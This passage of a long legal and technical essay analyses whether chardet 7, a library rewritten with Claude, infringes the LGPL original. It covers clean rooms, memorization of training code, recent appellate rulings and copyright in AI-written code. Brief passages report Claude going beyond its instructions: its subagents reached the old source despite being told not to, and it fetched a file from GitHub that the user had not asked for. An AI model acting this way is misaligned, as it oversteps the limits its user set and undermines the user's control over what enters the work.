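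Knowledge of a particular piece of code is different. If he had remembered step by step how a method in the Hebrew probers weighed its evidence, and had dictated those steps to Claude, he might have passed on protected expression, even in his own words. A broad description such as "run the fastest checks first" is an idea, but a specification gets closer to a paraphrase as it takes more detail from the old code, and the boundary isn't always clear. A strict clean room therefore has a monitor read the specification before the implementers do.

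Willison recalls a comment that it would be absurd to bar Blanchard from writing an encoding detector because he had volunteered to maintain one. Copyright law largely avoids that result. If exposure to the original code were enough to settle the question, as Pilgrim suggests, every contributor to a copyleft project would risk losing the right to write a competing program.

### The chardet arrangement, role by role

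Blanchard describes himself as the spec writer and Claude as the implementer. The comparison below follows the roles in the Sedona guide.

| Role | Strict clean room | chardet 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A dirty team describes behavior and then stays away from the coding | Blanchard set the requirements and architecture, then directed the coding |
| Filter | A monitor checks the specification and all messages | Nobody; Blanchard himself approved or refused some of Claude's requests |
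| Implementation | A clean team has never seen the original | Claude had read five old files and knew chardet from training |
| Records | Both teams log their sources as they work | Claude Code saved transcripts; Blanchard assembled the timeline later |
| Final check | A monitor can examine the finished product | Blanchard ran the comparisons and published them |

Claude's reading of the old files has attracted the most attention, but the first row also matters because Blanchard reviewed and tested everything Claude wrote. In a strict clean room, someone who knew the old code wouldn't correct drafts, because each correction could bring the new code closer to the old. If Blanchard rejected a function because it felt wrong, that judgment may have come from his familiarity with old chardet.

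The Sedona guide allows a project to keep people it can't do without, but suggests limiting them to high-level guidance, or to accepting or rejecting the finished product, and auditing what they contribute. Blanchard's list of thirteen requirements would fit within that limit, but five days of directing Claude would not.

Meeker's idea of the AI as a neutral party addresses the real problem that nobody can fully insulate a developer from public code. But a neutral party would have to be ignorant of the original and out of reach of the people who know it, and Claude was neither. The better argument for using an AI is that software can log every file and message that enters a model's context, whereas a human programmer can't list everything they have read about a program. A developer can also easily start a new session in which the model has no record of the last one.

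Kladaric thinks language models make clean-room arguments meaningless, because the method assumes that someone either has or hasn't seen the code. Clean rooms work best when that distinction is clear, but courts have also dealt with people who had seen the code, such as Kaneko, by looking at what they produced. Kladaric's objection therefore counts against anyone who calls an AI rewrite a clean room, which Blanchard doesn't. It is a much weaker objection to Blanchard's claim that the finished code is independent.

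### What a stricter AI process would record and enforce

A maintainer who wanted stronger evidence could use two separate sets of sessions. In the first, a model reads the old library and writes a specification and tests. A person who doesn't work on the new code then removes anything that describes the old program's internal structure, along with names and tables that compatibility doesn't require. In the second set, a model writes the new library from that material on a machine with no copy of the original.

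Technical controls have to enforce the separation, since instructions alone didn't keep Claude's subagents away from the old source. A stricter setup would block internet access except to a list of approved pages and remove the GitHub connector. Comparison tests are a less obvious way for the old code to leak in. Blanchard's sessions installed old versions of chardet to compare their results with the new one's. Python packages usually contain readable source code, so these installations would have put the old files back on his disk, though he reports that Claude observed only the output. It would be safer to run the old library on another computer that accepts test files and returns only the detected encoding.

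The record should include the prompts, the session logs, and who granted each permission request. Blanchard's account doesn't identify who did so on 27 February. The maintainer should also note the model version and keep each version of the specification, with the monitor's changes, and any discarded attempts.

Some accidental contamination will still happen, and the Sedona guide lists remedies from quarantining documents to starting again with a new team. The right remedy depends partly on whether the contamination affects the whole project or a part that can be separated. A restart may take human programmers months, but a model can rewrite a small module in minutes. Blanchard could still have a fresh session rewrite the 27 February compatibility code from the published documentation.

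None of these measures can remove what a model learned in training. The Sedona guide suggests that AI tools might reduce contamination by people, but it assumes that the tools were not trained on the protected material. Because chardet is public and widely used, a maintainer would struggle to find a capable model that was not trained on it.

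## Whether training on the original taints what the model writes

Claude had learned from chardet's source code before Blanchard began the rewrite, and denying it permissions during the rewrite couldn't change that. Critics who say the training taints chardet 7 may mean that Anthropic broke the law by training on LGPL code, that Claude itself is a derivative work of chardet, or that the code Claude wrote for Blanchard is one. People often argue for one of these claims and then draw a conclusion that depends on another. Chardet 7 could fall under the LGPL only if the third claim is true.

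### Training, the model and its output

To train a model, a company has to copy the training files onto its own machines. If a court found that Anthropic had no right to copy chardet, Anthropic would have infringed by making those copies, and the copyright holders could sue it. But Blanchard didn't make them, and the ruling wouldn't mean that chardet 7 contains any of Pilgrim's expression. Training may not even breach the LGPL, which lets anyone copy the library and mostly sets conditions for people who distribute it.

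The claim that Claude is itself a derivative work is somewhat plausible. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. If someone can extract a long passage of the original from the weights, there is a good argument that they contain a copy of it, as a Munich court held for song lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. In the United States, Pilgrim would have to show under *Rimini* that the weights incorporate protected expression from chardet.

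Even if he succeeded, Claude's output wouldn't automatically fall under the license. Section 0 of the LGPL allows anyone to run a program that uses the library, and covers the program's output "only if its contents constitute a work based on the Library". The Free Software Foundation wrote that sentence in the 1990s with ordinary programming tools in mind, but it fits a language model well. Someone would still have to compare what Claude wrote with old chardet to determine whether it was based on it.

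Lawful training wouldn't protect the output either. If Claude reproduced one of Pilgrim's probers from memory, the result would still be a copy, even if courts had approved of training on public code.

According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), music publishers accuse Anthropic of infringing copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's output. Anthropic answers that a court must judge training separately from output, and that users, not Anthropic, supply the "volitional conduct" behind any lyrics Claude produces. The court had scheduled a hearing on both sides' motions for 21 October 2026. If a court accepted the argument about users, Blanchard would be responsible for any old code that Claude reproduced at his request, though he would be liable anyway for publishing it.

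### What Claude remembered of chardet

Blanchard tested Claude's knowledge of the old library by asking it to describe the architecture in as much detail as it could, without searching the web or running outside commands. He then checked the description against version 5.2.0, the latest release available when Claude Opus 4.6 was trained.

Claude did very well on the state machines. It described their two tables correctly and worked out that the bytes C4 E3 are invalid in UTF-8 but valid in GB2312. It noted that they are also valid in Shift_JIS, where C4 is a complete character and E3 can begin another. It also correctly explained how the old library would choose between the two valid encodings, since the Japanese frequency table would give the text a very low score and the Chinese table a high one.

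Claude was less reliable on details. It got the class hierarchy of the probers wrong, left out the probers for MacRoman, CP949 and Johab, and gave an incorrect formula for confidence in UTF-8. In the old code, only three states have names, START, ERROR and ITS_ME, and the rest are plain numbers. Claude gave the others the sensible names ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE, after the number of bytes still to come, but these names don't appear in chardet.

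The transcript of 27 February contains a similar slip. After reading the old source, Claude wrote that a setting was called MINIMUM_THRESHOLD and "not MINIMUM_CONFIDENCE", so it had apparently expected the wrong name. It had learned the old design in training but needed the file for exact names and values.

Most of what Claude remembered accurately of the original is method, which copyright doesn't protect, and chardet 7 hardly uses it. If Claude had written mostly from memory, the new library would probably contain probers or state machines.

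The test does show that the log of files Claude read leaves out an important kind of exposure. Most of the files in the log were largely Blanchard's own work, and Claude couldn't have learned the era assignments in training because they were new in 6.0.0. But it did learn older material in training, including the probers, state machines and frequency tables that go back to Pilgrim and Netscape, which Blanchard has no right to relicense. The files containing that material never entered Claude's context, but the model had some knowledge of them throughout the rewrite.

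Blanchard's test also probably understates what Claude can reproduce, because he asked for a description and not for code. A model given the opening of a file may continue it more accurately than it could describe it. A better test would give Claude the first fifty lines of several old chardet files and compare its continuations with the real ones. Files written after Claude's training would serve as a control, since it could only guess how they continue. Anyone with access to the same model could run this test, because the old chardet code is public. Accurate continuations would prove only that Claude was able to copy the old code, so someone would still have to look for that code in chardet 7.

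### How models come to repeat their training data

Blanchard says a model can't reliably reconstruct exact code because its training data blends millions of files. That is usually true, but models can reproduce some passages verbatim. Hanmongkolchai (2025), in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique to Large Language Model Code*, describes a 2021 experiment by the programmer Armin Ronacher. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, gave him the entire fast inverse square root function from the game Quake, including the comments. The game's source code is under the GPL.

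That function is famous, and programmers have copied it all over the web. Models memorize a passage much more readily if it occurs many times in their training data. No part of the old chardet is as famous, but it is one of the most downloaded Python libraries, and other projects have shipped copies of it. Claude may well be able to recite parts of it, or to reproduce their logic in different wording, which Meeus and colleagues found models can do.

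Even a precise general rate of memorization couldn't show whether Claude repeated protected code in chardet 7. If a model did so in one program out of a thousand, chardet 7 could be that program or one of the other 999. Chardet 7's source is public, so it makes more sense to check the code itself for copying.

Blanchard told Claude not to use LGPL or GPL code, hoping this would at least prevent blatant copying. He says research suggests that such instructions reduce reproduction but don't eliminate it, though he gives no figures. They can't eliminate it because a model has no record of which training file led it to write a particular line, or of that file's license. Claude can refuse to write out a file it recognizes, but it can't check every function against its training data. The instruction may have helped more with the design, because Claude could recognize old chardet's structure and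 avoid proposing it again.

A filter on the output works regardless of how the model behaves. Hanmongkolchai describes one in GitHub Copilot that searches public code for the model's output and blocks matches. He points out that partial matches may get through, and that the filter is no use to people working on open-source projects, who expect to reproduce their own code. The second objection doesn't apply to a rewrite, because a maintainer wants to know about any match with the old version. Running the search after every session would catch a problem while it is still easy to fix.

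### Doe v. GitHub

American courts have begun to rule on models trained on other people's code. In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and a related tool, Codex. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), the companies had trained these tools on billions of lines of public code, including everything in GitHub's public repositories. The programmers gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim" and alleged that it would do so more often as the model grew.

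After two rounds of dismissals, the complaint contained one claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and two for breach of contract. None was an ordinary copyright infringement claim, so the appeals court had no reason to decide whether Copilot's output was a derivative work.

The DMCA claim relied on section 1202(b), which prohibits intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as the author's name, the copyright notice or the license terms. Open-source licenses commonly require every copy to keep this information, but the programmers said Copilot left it out. In slides on the case, the law professor Contreras (2026) distinguishes two versions of the argument. On the input theory, GitHub removed the notices from stored software to train Copilot. On the output theory, the violation occurs when Copilot produces code based on its training data and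 omits the notices.

On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit let the programmers bring the claim because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but it rejected the output theory. In the court's view, Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing one from an existing copy. By this logic, a programmer removes a notice by deleting the header from a copy of universaldetector.py, but not by writing a similar file from memory without the header. The court refused to consider the input theory, which the programmers had forfeited. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they hadn't made it clear enough that they were pursuing it.

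The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting the companies, celebrated in *Doe v. Github* (CCIA, 2026) that the Ninth Circuit had saved AI training. That overstates the ruling, because the court declined to consider the only theory about training. But the article acknowledges that AI-generated code can still infringe, and that similarity between two works can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as a win for programmers and other internet users.

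The court applied the phrase "new works" to output that, according to the complaint, was sometimes almost identical to the plaintiffs' code. In a passage that CCIA quotes, the court also said that the absence of a notice from "a similar or derivative work" isn't enough for a DMCA claim. So a program can be new in the sense of section 1202 and still be a derivative work that infringes copyright, which limits how much the phrase helps defenders of AI rewrites.

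Under the decision, Pilgrim can't win a DMCA case in the Ninth Circuit just by showing that chardet 7 resembles his library and lacks his notice. He might argue that the compatibility code is different, because Claude wrote it with a copy of universaldetector.py in its context. But he would have to show that someone intentionally removed the notice and had reason to know that this would help or hide an infringement. Claude took little from the file, and that is weak support for such a claim.

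The contract claims are still pending. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reported that the trial court declined to dismiss the claim that the defendants had breached open-source licenses. That claim could lead to a ruling on whether a company violates such a license by training a model on the code or supplying output without attribution. A win for the programmers might encourage chardet's contributors to sue Anthropic. It would hardly affect Blanchard, because he didn't train Claude and his obligations under the LGPL depend on what he published.

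Before the Ninth Circuit's decision, Bersh (2026) argued in *Beyond Infringement* that section 1202 was never meant to settle the main copyright question about generative AI, and that courts should answer that question on its merits. The ruling leaves them free to do so. Anthropic cited the ruling in the lyrics case the day after it was issued, but only against the publishers' DMCA claim.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

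Less than two weeks later, another appeals court ruled against a company that had trained an AI system on copyrighted text. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, the doctrine that excuses some unauthorized copying.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each decision. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a rival search engine that answered plain-English questions with passages from judges' opinions. As the court recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages labeled by how well they answered it. The writers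 based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the passages labeled "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

The Third Circuit held on 29 September 2026 that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. The court stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross had compared itself with Westlaw in advertisements, and some law firms had switched.

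The court noted that Ross's search engine was not generative AI and wrote nothing new. The engine returned passages from judicial opinions, in which Thomson Reuters claims no copyright, and never displayed a headnote. A company can therefore be liable for what it copied to train a system even if the system's answers contain none of the copied text. The ruling gave Thomson Reuters no rights in the passages that lawyers found with the engine. Likewise, if Anthropic had infringed by training on chardet, that alone wouldn't give Pilgrim any rights in code that Claude wrote for Blanchard.

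It is uncertain how far the decision will affect companies like Anthropic. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) wrote in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross differed from the big AI defendants because its tool generated nothing, competed directly with the source, and used legal summaries of relatively low creativity. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) nonetheless sees the decision as a warning to those defendants. A California judge, however, has held that Meta's training was fair use. The plaintiffs in that case asked for permission to appeal and pointed to divergent rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. It is therefore still unclear whether training on chardet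 was lawful.

The originality ruling in *Ross* could matter more for chardet. The Third Circuit found Westlaw's headnotes creative enough for copyright, even though its editors generally follow the language of the opinions they summarize. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger rule wrong. If other courts require as little creativity, Pilgrim could argue that copyright covers small tables and lists of choices in old chardet that would otherwise be filtered out.

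The trial judge in *Ross* was fairly strict about which headnotes counted. Of the 2,830 that Ross's own expert had identified as close to the memo questions, he found infringement only for the 2,243 where the question closely followed the headnote and the headnote clearly departed from the judicial opinion it summarized. A similar approach to the table of equivalent encodings would remove the entries that follow a published standard and leave a handful of unusual ones.

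### Kooyman's objection and Perens's answer

Zoë Kooyman of the Free Software Foundation objects that there is nothing "clean" about a model that has ingested the code it is supposed to replace. She is right that "clean" is the wrong label, since Claude could explain old chardet's state machines byte by byte. Blanchard acknowledges that engineers in traditional clean rooms hadn't memorized the source, and calls this "a real difference".

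The objection also raises a reasonable concern about evidence. When a human programmer claims never to have seen a program, a court can usually check where they worked and what they read. Nobody outside Anthropic can list what Claude was trained on, which includes far more code than any person could read. If chardet 7 contained an unusual passage from the old library, Blanchard couldn't plausibly call it a coincidence.

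But an unclean process doesn't by itself produce a derivative work. Claude was also trained on the source of many other programs, under often incompatible licenses. If training were enough, everything it writes would derive from all of them, and nobody could publish its code under any license. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similarly broad idea of derivation in *Rimini*. Kooyman's point is a good reason to examine the new code closely, but that examination would still have to find protected expression from the original.

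Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, is much less worried. Blanchard quotes his description of AI as "a blender that mixes something close to the sum of human knowledge". Perens considers the result "unrecognizable as derived from any one source". He therefore doesn't recommend rejecting an AI-written open-source program over legal risk "at this time", if someone has verified that its similarity to other works is low.

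The blender analogy fits ordinary code, such as a command-line parser, because the model has seen many examples of it. It is less convincing for a specialized task. There are few well-known encoding detectors, and several of them, including chardet, draw on the same Netscape research. If someone asks for a Python encoding detector called chardet, with chardet's functions and parameters, the model's most probable answer may draw heavily on one source. Models can also reproduce some training code whole, as the Quake function shows.

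Perens's advice is also narrower than Blanchard suggests. It concerns the risk to people who use such a program, which may be low simply because nobody is likely to sue them. It is hard to show with a score that a program meets his condition about similarity, because a derived program can score very low. His view of what a claimant has to prove is better supported than Kooyman's, but he is also confident that the blending has worked, and that needs to be checked for each program.

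### A model trained only on permitted code

One way to meet Kooyman's objection would be to use a model that has never seen the old code to write the new code. In 2025, Hanmongkolchai tested a version of this idea, which he named the "Chinese Wall" after an older term for a clean room. A strong model reads the task and the existing code and adds instructions as comments. A weaker model, whose developers were more careful about the licenses of its training data, then writes the code.

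He used CanItEdit, a set of 105 Python problems in which a model has to change existing code so that it passes tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the instructions once for each problem, and three smaller models then made 20 attempts each. The table gives the share of attempts that passed when the problem came with a detailed description.

| Model that wrote the code | On its own | With Gemini's instructions |
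|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1 | 9.1% | 21.2% |
| StarCoder2 Instruct | 35.1% | 42.1% |
| Phi-4 | 54.7% | 68.7% |

Phi-4 with Gemini's instructions did better than Gemini alone, which passed on 57.7% of its attempts, so dividing the work doesn't have to make the result worse. But Gemini alone solved 94% of the problems at least once in 20 attempts, while Phi-4 with instructions solved only 72%. A likely reason is that Phi-4 received the same instructions every time, so one bad set could make all 20 attempts fail.

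The models that did best are the least suitable for the purpose. Microsoft hasn't disclosed what it trained Phi-4 on. StarCoder2's training data includes code with no stated license, which nobody has clear permission to reuse. Only Comma, the weakest, comes close to what a careful maintainer would want, because its developers limited its data to openly licensed and public domain material. Even with help, it failed almost four times out of five on short exercises, so it could hardly have written a library of 4,000 lines. But Comma is small and had not been trained to follow instructions, and a larger model trained on the same kind of data might do much better.

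A weak implementer also creates a legal difficulty because it needs more detailed instructions, and if those come from a model exposed to the old program, they may carry over its structure step by step. Hanmongkolchai's procedure has no monitor to remove such details, and he doesn't claim that it would satisfy every legal requirement of a clean room.

The training data's license labels may also be wrong. Hanmongkolchai cites a warning from the team behind Comma's data that people often republish code online under the wrong license, which the team calls license laundering. LGPL code could get into the data without any bad intent. The popular Python library requests, which is under the permissive Apache license, included a copy of chardet for years, so a filter that checked only each project's main license would have accepted Pilgrim's code.

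## Whether code written by Claude has a copyright

If nothing protected from old chardet reached the new library, Pilgrim has no rights in it, whatever Claude learned in training. Blanchard may not have any either. A license is a copyright owner's permission, and in the United States a work has a copyright owner only if its author was human. Blanchard told Pilgrim that he had designed and reviewed every part of chardet 7 but hadn't written the code by hand, so the code he put a license on may have no copyright owner.

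### What Thaler v. Perlmutter decided

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to register the copyright in a picture it had made, naming the machine as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025).

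The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the court inferred its meaning from the rest of the statute. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, widows and children inherit some of the author's rights, and a transfer needs the owner's signature. The court didn't treat any one of these as a requirement, since a childless author is still an author, but it reasoned that together they make sense only for human beings. It also noted that the Act treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them. The court relied too on a commission that Congress set up in the 1970s, which compared a computer to a camera or typewriter and called it an "inert instrument".

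The typewriter comparison fits Claude badly, because Claude fetched universaldetector.py from GitHub when its user had asked for something else. But this doesn't help the case for a copyright in chardet 7, because the more of the code Claude decided, the less of it Blanchard can claim as his own.

Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had made and used the machine. The court refused to consider this argument because he raised it too late, after telling the Copyright Office the opposite. It said that people can have a copyright in work they make with AI's help, as long as the author is the person and not the machine, but left open how much the person must contribute. Blanchard would name himself as the author on an application, so this ruling alone wouldn't defeat his claim.

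The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, the day chardet 7.0.0 came out. The Court gave no reasons, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026). Three days later, a reader of Corbet's article asked whether there was already a precedent that nobody can copyright a language model's output. Kühn (2026), in *No Serious Implications for FOSS from SCOTUS' Denial*, had just told free software developers not to panic, because the Supreme Court had let the lower court's ruling stand without endorsing it and the case was very limited in scope. Kühn is right, because the ruling only rules out Claude as the author, and nobody claims that Claude is the author.

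### What the Copyright Office accepts

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) takes the view that people keep their copyright when they use AI as an aid, and that their own expression stays protected even if AI material surrounds it. But copyright doesn't cover material if no human sufficiently controlled its expressive elements, and the Office thought that prompts alone didn't give enough control with the technology generally available in January 2025.

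*Understanding the copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the U.S. Copyright Office's reasoning that prompts work as instructions that convey ideas, and that even a very detailed prompt doesn't control how the system carries it out. The Office tested this with a prompt for a picture of a cat. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* lists details in the output that the prompt hadn't specified, including the cat's breed, its pose and a stray human hand. The Office didn't accept that revising a prompt many times makes a difference.

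The Copyright Office does recognize other contributions. Someone can creatively select and arrange AI material, modify it enough that the changes are themselves original, or put their own work into the system. Mondaq's *US Copyright Office* gives the example of an artist who feeds in a drawing that remains perceptible in the output. The artist is the author of at least that portion.

This is an agency's reading of the law, and courts don't have to follow it. Jason Allen is challenging it in a federal court in Colorado. Allen entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney, chose one result, touched it up in Photoshop and won a state art competition with it. The Office was willing to register Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the Midjourney image underneath, but he wanted to register the whole picture.

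The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (16 January 2026) compares Allen to a collector who gives a painter general directions and reviews several attempts before accepting one. It also cites a three-word prompt for an owl-shaped pitcher that produced twelve quite different pitchers. If the prompt left that much open, the person who typed it can't have determined what the pitchers looked like. Moumoula and colleagues found that identical instructions also produced very different rewrites of code.

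The brief also cites a software case that closely resembles Blanchard's. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a company's representative told programmers which tasks a payroll program should perform and how it should sort the data. She wrote none of the code, and the Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author. The brief contrasts this with a case about a man who assembled maps and gave a printing firm specific instructions for combining them. He could be the author because the firm only had to carry out his instructions mechanically. Blanchard knew far more about programming than the representative in *Payday*, who understood no computer language, but Claude did much more than transcribe.

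The government's lawyers say in a footnote to their brief that the case doesn't concern newer models that can revise their earlier output on request, which makes it less useful as a guide to chardet. Nothing showed that Allen's first 623 prompts had influenced the 624th, and each time he could only take the whole image or try again. Claude Code edits existing files, so Blanchard could keep what he liked and ask for changes to the rest. Even if Allen loses, a court could decide that this kind of work gives a person enough control for copyright.

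Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described Allen's case as still pending on 28 May, and Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists no ruling. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) describes a 2026 lawsuit in which Ankit Sahni wants to register a sunset photograph that he had an AI tool restyle after Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. These cases are all about pictures. A court deciding a case about code would also have to consider that copyright leaves much of a program unprotected even when a person writes all of it.

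### Which parts of chardet 7 could be Blanchard's

| What Blanchard contributed | Chance that it makes him an author | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The thirteen requirements | Very low | They state goals, such as speed and a compatible interface |
| The architecture | Moderate at best | A program's structure can be expression, but Claude helped to draft the design |
| Review and testing | Low | Approving code adds nothing to it |
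| Rounds of corrections | Uncertain | It depends on how exactly he told Claude what to write |
| Files he wrote for version 6.0.0 | Good for the table of eras | His own choices are still visible in the new library |

*Altai* allows copyright in a program's structure, so if Blanchard worked out the architecture, including the stages and what each should pass to the next, he might be its author even though Claude wrote every function. The transcripts would have to show which decisions were his and which Claude had proposed. But in his defense against Pilgrim, Blanchard argues that other detectors arrived at the same basic techniques because the problem requires them. If that is true, a court would filter those techniques out of his copyright too. For example, he can't claim the order of the opening checks as creative if he argues against Pilgrim that it is unavoidable.

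The wording of each request for a correction matters. Dictating the conditions of a loop comes closer to writing the program than asking Claude to fix a wrong result for Turkish text, which describes what the program should do. Blanchard says he was "deeply involved in designing, reviewing, and iterating on every aspect", which doesn't show which kinds of request he made, but the transcripts might. His effort won't help him, since US courts stopped accepting effort alone as grounds for copyright after *Feist*.

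Blanchard's strongest claim is to the era assignments, which he made for version 6.0.0 and told Claude to adopt. They are like the artist's drawing in Mondaq's example, except that a table of labels survives more completely than a drawing would. In Sahni's case, the Office objected that the tool had generated the picture's expressive elements. That objection would not apply to labels Claude had adopted unchanged. But Blanchard's copyright would cover only his selection of labels, not the code that uses them.

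The files with byte-pair statistics probably have no copyright in the United States, because a program produced them by counting pairs in an existing text collection. The counts would have no human author even if Blanchard had written the counting program himself, without Claude. Someone who chose and cleaned the texts with some creativity might have a thin claim to the collection, but hardly to the resulting numbers.

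American authors generally have to register their copyright before they can sue, and the Copyright Office requires applicants to exclude AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount of it. Git lists Blanchard as the author of every line of version 7.0.0, but it only records the name on each commit, whether or not that person wrote the code. Anyone who relied on it for a copyright application would risk making a false statement.

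Applicants can register AI-assisted code by disclaiming "source code generated by artificial intelligence" without going through the program line by line, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky*. Enforcing the copyright is harder, because they have to show in court that the defendant copied something a human wrote. Blanchard published his transcripts to show where chardet 7.0's code came from, but a defendant could use them to show how little of it he wrote.

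Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are responding to this uncertainty by documenting their engineers' contributions and relying more on trade secrets. A software library whose code is public can document contributions but can't protect that code as a trade secret.

### Why a contract with Anthropic doesn't help

In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms assigned to the user all of Anthropic's rights, "if any", in what Claude writes. Its commercial terms also left the output to the customer, with the same qualifier on the rights assigned. For chardet 7, that qualifier matters more than the assignment, because Anthropic may have had no rights to assign.

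An assignment transfers an existing right from one owner to another, so if Claude's code has no copyright, Anthropic has none to assign. Thaler made a similar mistake when he argued that he owned the picture as the machine's employer. The trial judge, whom Millett quotes, answered that the rule on employers presupposes "that an interest exists to be claimed". In the United States, federal copyright exists only where Congress provides it by statute, so two parties can't create one by agreement.

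The terms still help Blanchard because they stop Anthropic from claiming the code. But they bind only Anthropic and its customer, whereas a copyright would also bind a stranger who downloads chardet 7 and has no agreement with either of them.

### What a license does without a copyright

If a program has no copyright, people can ignore its license. A publisher might try to enforce the terms as a contract instead, but people who don't need permission to copy the program have little reason to agree to a contract.

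If the code had no copyright, Blanchard would lose very little by it, because he chose the MIT license. He would mainly lose the right to insist that users keep his copyright notice. Several readers of Corbet's article made this point. One, vadim, wrote that MIT is "already very close to no copyright at all" and that copyright matters for licenses like the GPL. Another, dskoll, added that anyone could combine public domain code with new LGPL code and publish the result under the LGPL. Pilgrim could do this with chardet 7. The LGPL would cover his additions, but anyone could still take the unprotected code from Blanchard's version.

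A copyleft project has much more to lose if Claude's code has no copyright. If Blanchard had kept the LGPL for chardet 7, a company could still take the detection pipeline, improve it, and sell the improved version without releasing its source. Blanchard could sue if the company copied the table of eras, but it could write its own in an afternoon. Projects that people wrote mostly by hand are in a better position, because their licenses still cover the human code and a company that wanted only the AI-written parts would have to separate them first.

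Separating the human-written code from the AI-written code may be difficult enough to deter people from copying either. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes people on social media who announce that they will copy popular AI-made works because the works have no copyright. Doing this with a program is risky, because the copier usually can't see which functions a person wrote or rewrote, and a single substantial one could be enough for a lawsuit. A maintainer who wants copyleft to hold should therefore keep records of human work, and preferably do some of that work in the parts competitors would most want to take.

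### The switch to 0BSD

Blanchard explains the move from MIT to 0BSD in a footnote. He calls 0BSD "a public-domain-equivalent license" and says it sidesteps the question of whether AI-generated code can have a copyright. This is largely true for users. If Blanchard owns the code, the license lets them do anything with it, including copying it, selling it and leaving out his name. They can do the same if nobody owns it, because they then need no permission. Under MIT, they would have had to keep the notice to be safe, without knowing whether anyone could enforce that requirement.

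The MIT license requires copies of the code to include a statement that Blanchard holds the copyright, which may be untrue for nearly all the code. The new license, 0BSD, doesn't have that requirement, though it still disclaims any warranty.

But Blanchard can only license rights he has. If any of Pilgrim's or Netscape's expression survived in the compatibility code, neither 0BSD nor the earlier MIT license gives permission to use it. The switch to 0BSD may make such a problem slightly worse in practice, because copies can now circulate without a notice showing where the code came from.

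### Two mistaken conclusions

Claude's output can infringe someone else's copyright even if it has none of its own, though some people argue otherwise. A photocopy of a novel has no copyright of its own, because the person who made it added nothing original, but it still infringes the novelist's copyright. Blanchard could likewise be liable for publishing Claude's code even if he owns no copyright in it.

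Under copyright law, a work without an author belongs to nobody. If neither Claude nor Blanchard is the author of the code, it does not become Pilgrim's by default. His rights extend only to expression that he contributed to the old library.

The original author's rights wouldn't grow even if he won an infringement case. When a work uses someone else's copyrighted material, section 103(a) of the Copyright Act denies protection to "any part of the work in which such material has been used unlawfully". The infringer loses protection for that part, but the original author doesn't gain it. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), a writer had drafted a story for a fourth *Rocky* film without permission and later accused Sylvester Stallone of using it. The court held that the writer had no copyright in any of the story, because the *Rocky* characters appeared throughout it. Stallone was free to use the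 new ideas, but he didn't become the author of the draft.

The words "any part" limit the loss of copyright to the parts that use the original unlawfully. When Congress passed the Act, a House committee explained that an unauthorized translation of a novel gets no protection at all, because the original is present throughout. But the publisher of a poetry anthology that includes one poem without permission can still sue someone who copies the anthology. chardet 7 is much more like the anthology. If Claude carried protected code into the compatibility functions, Blanchard would lose any copyright he had in those functions, but not in his table of eras.

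Section 103(a) would apply only if the use was unlawful. The LGPL permits modified versions, so Blanchard could have lawfully built on the old code by keeping its license, but publishing the same material under MIT would have exceeded that permission. He has little to lose under section 103(a) because the MIT license already lets others copy his code. A company that sold a closed program made in the same way could lose much more, since it might owe damages to the original authors and be unable to stop rivals from copying the affected parts.

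Pilgrim might also win the case without bringing most of the new code under copyleft. Section 2(c) of the LGPL would require Blanchard to license all of chardet 7 under the LGPL if he wanted to keep distributing it. But the license would not restrict the use of the parts that Claude wrote without copying anything, so anyone could take those parts out and use them in a closed-source product.
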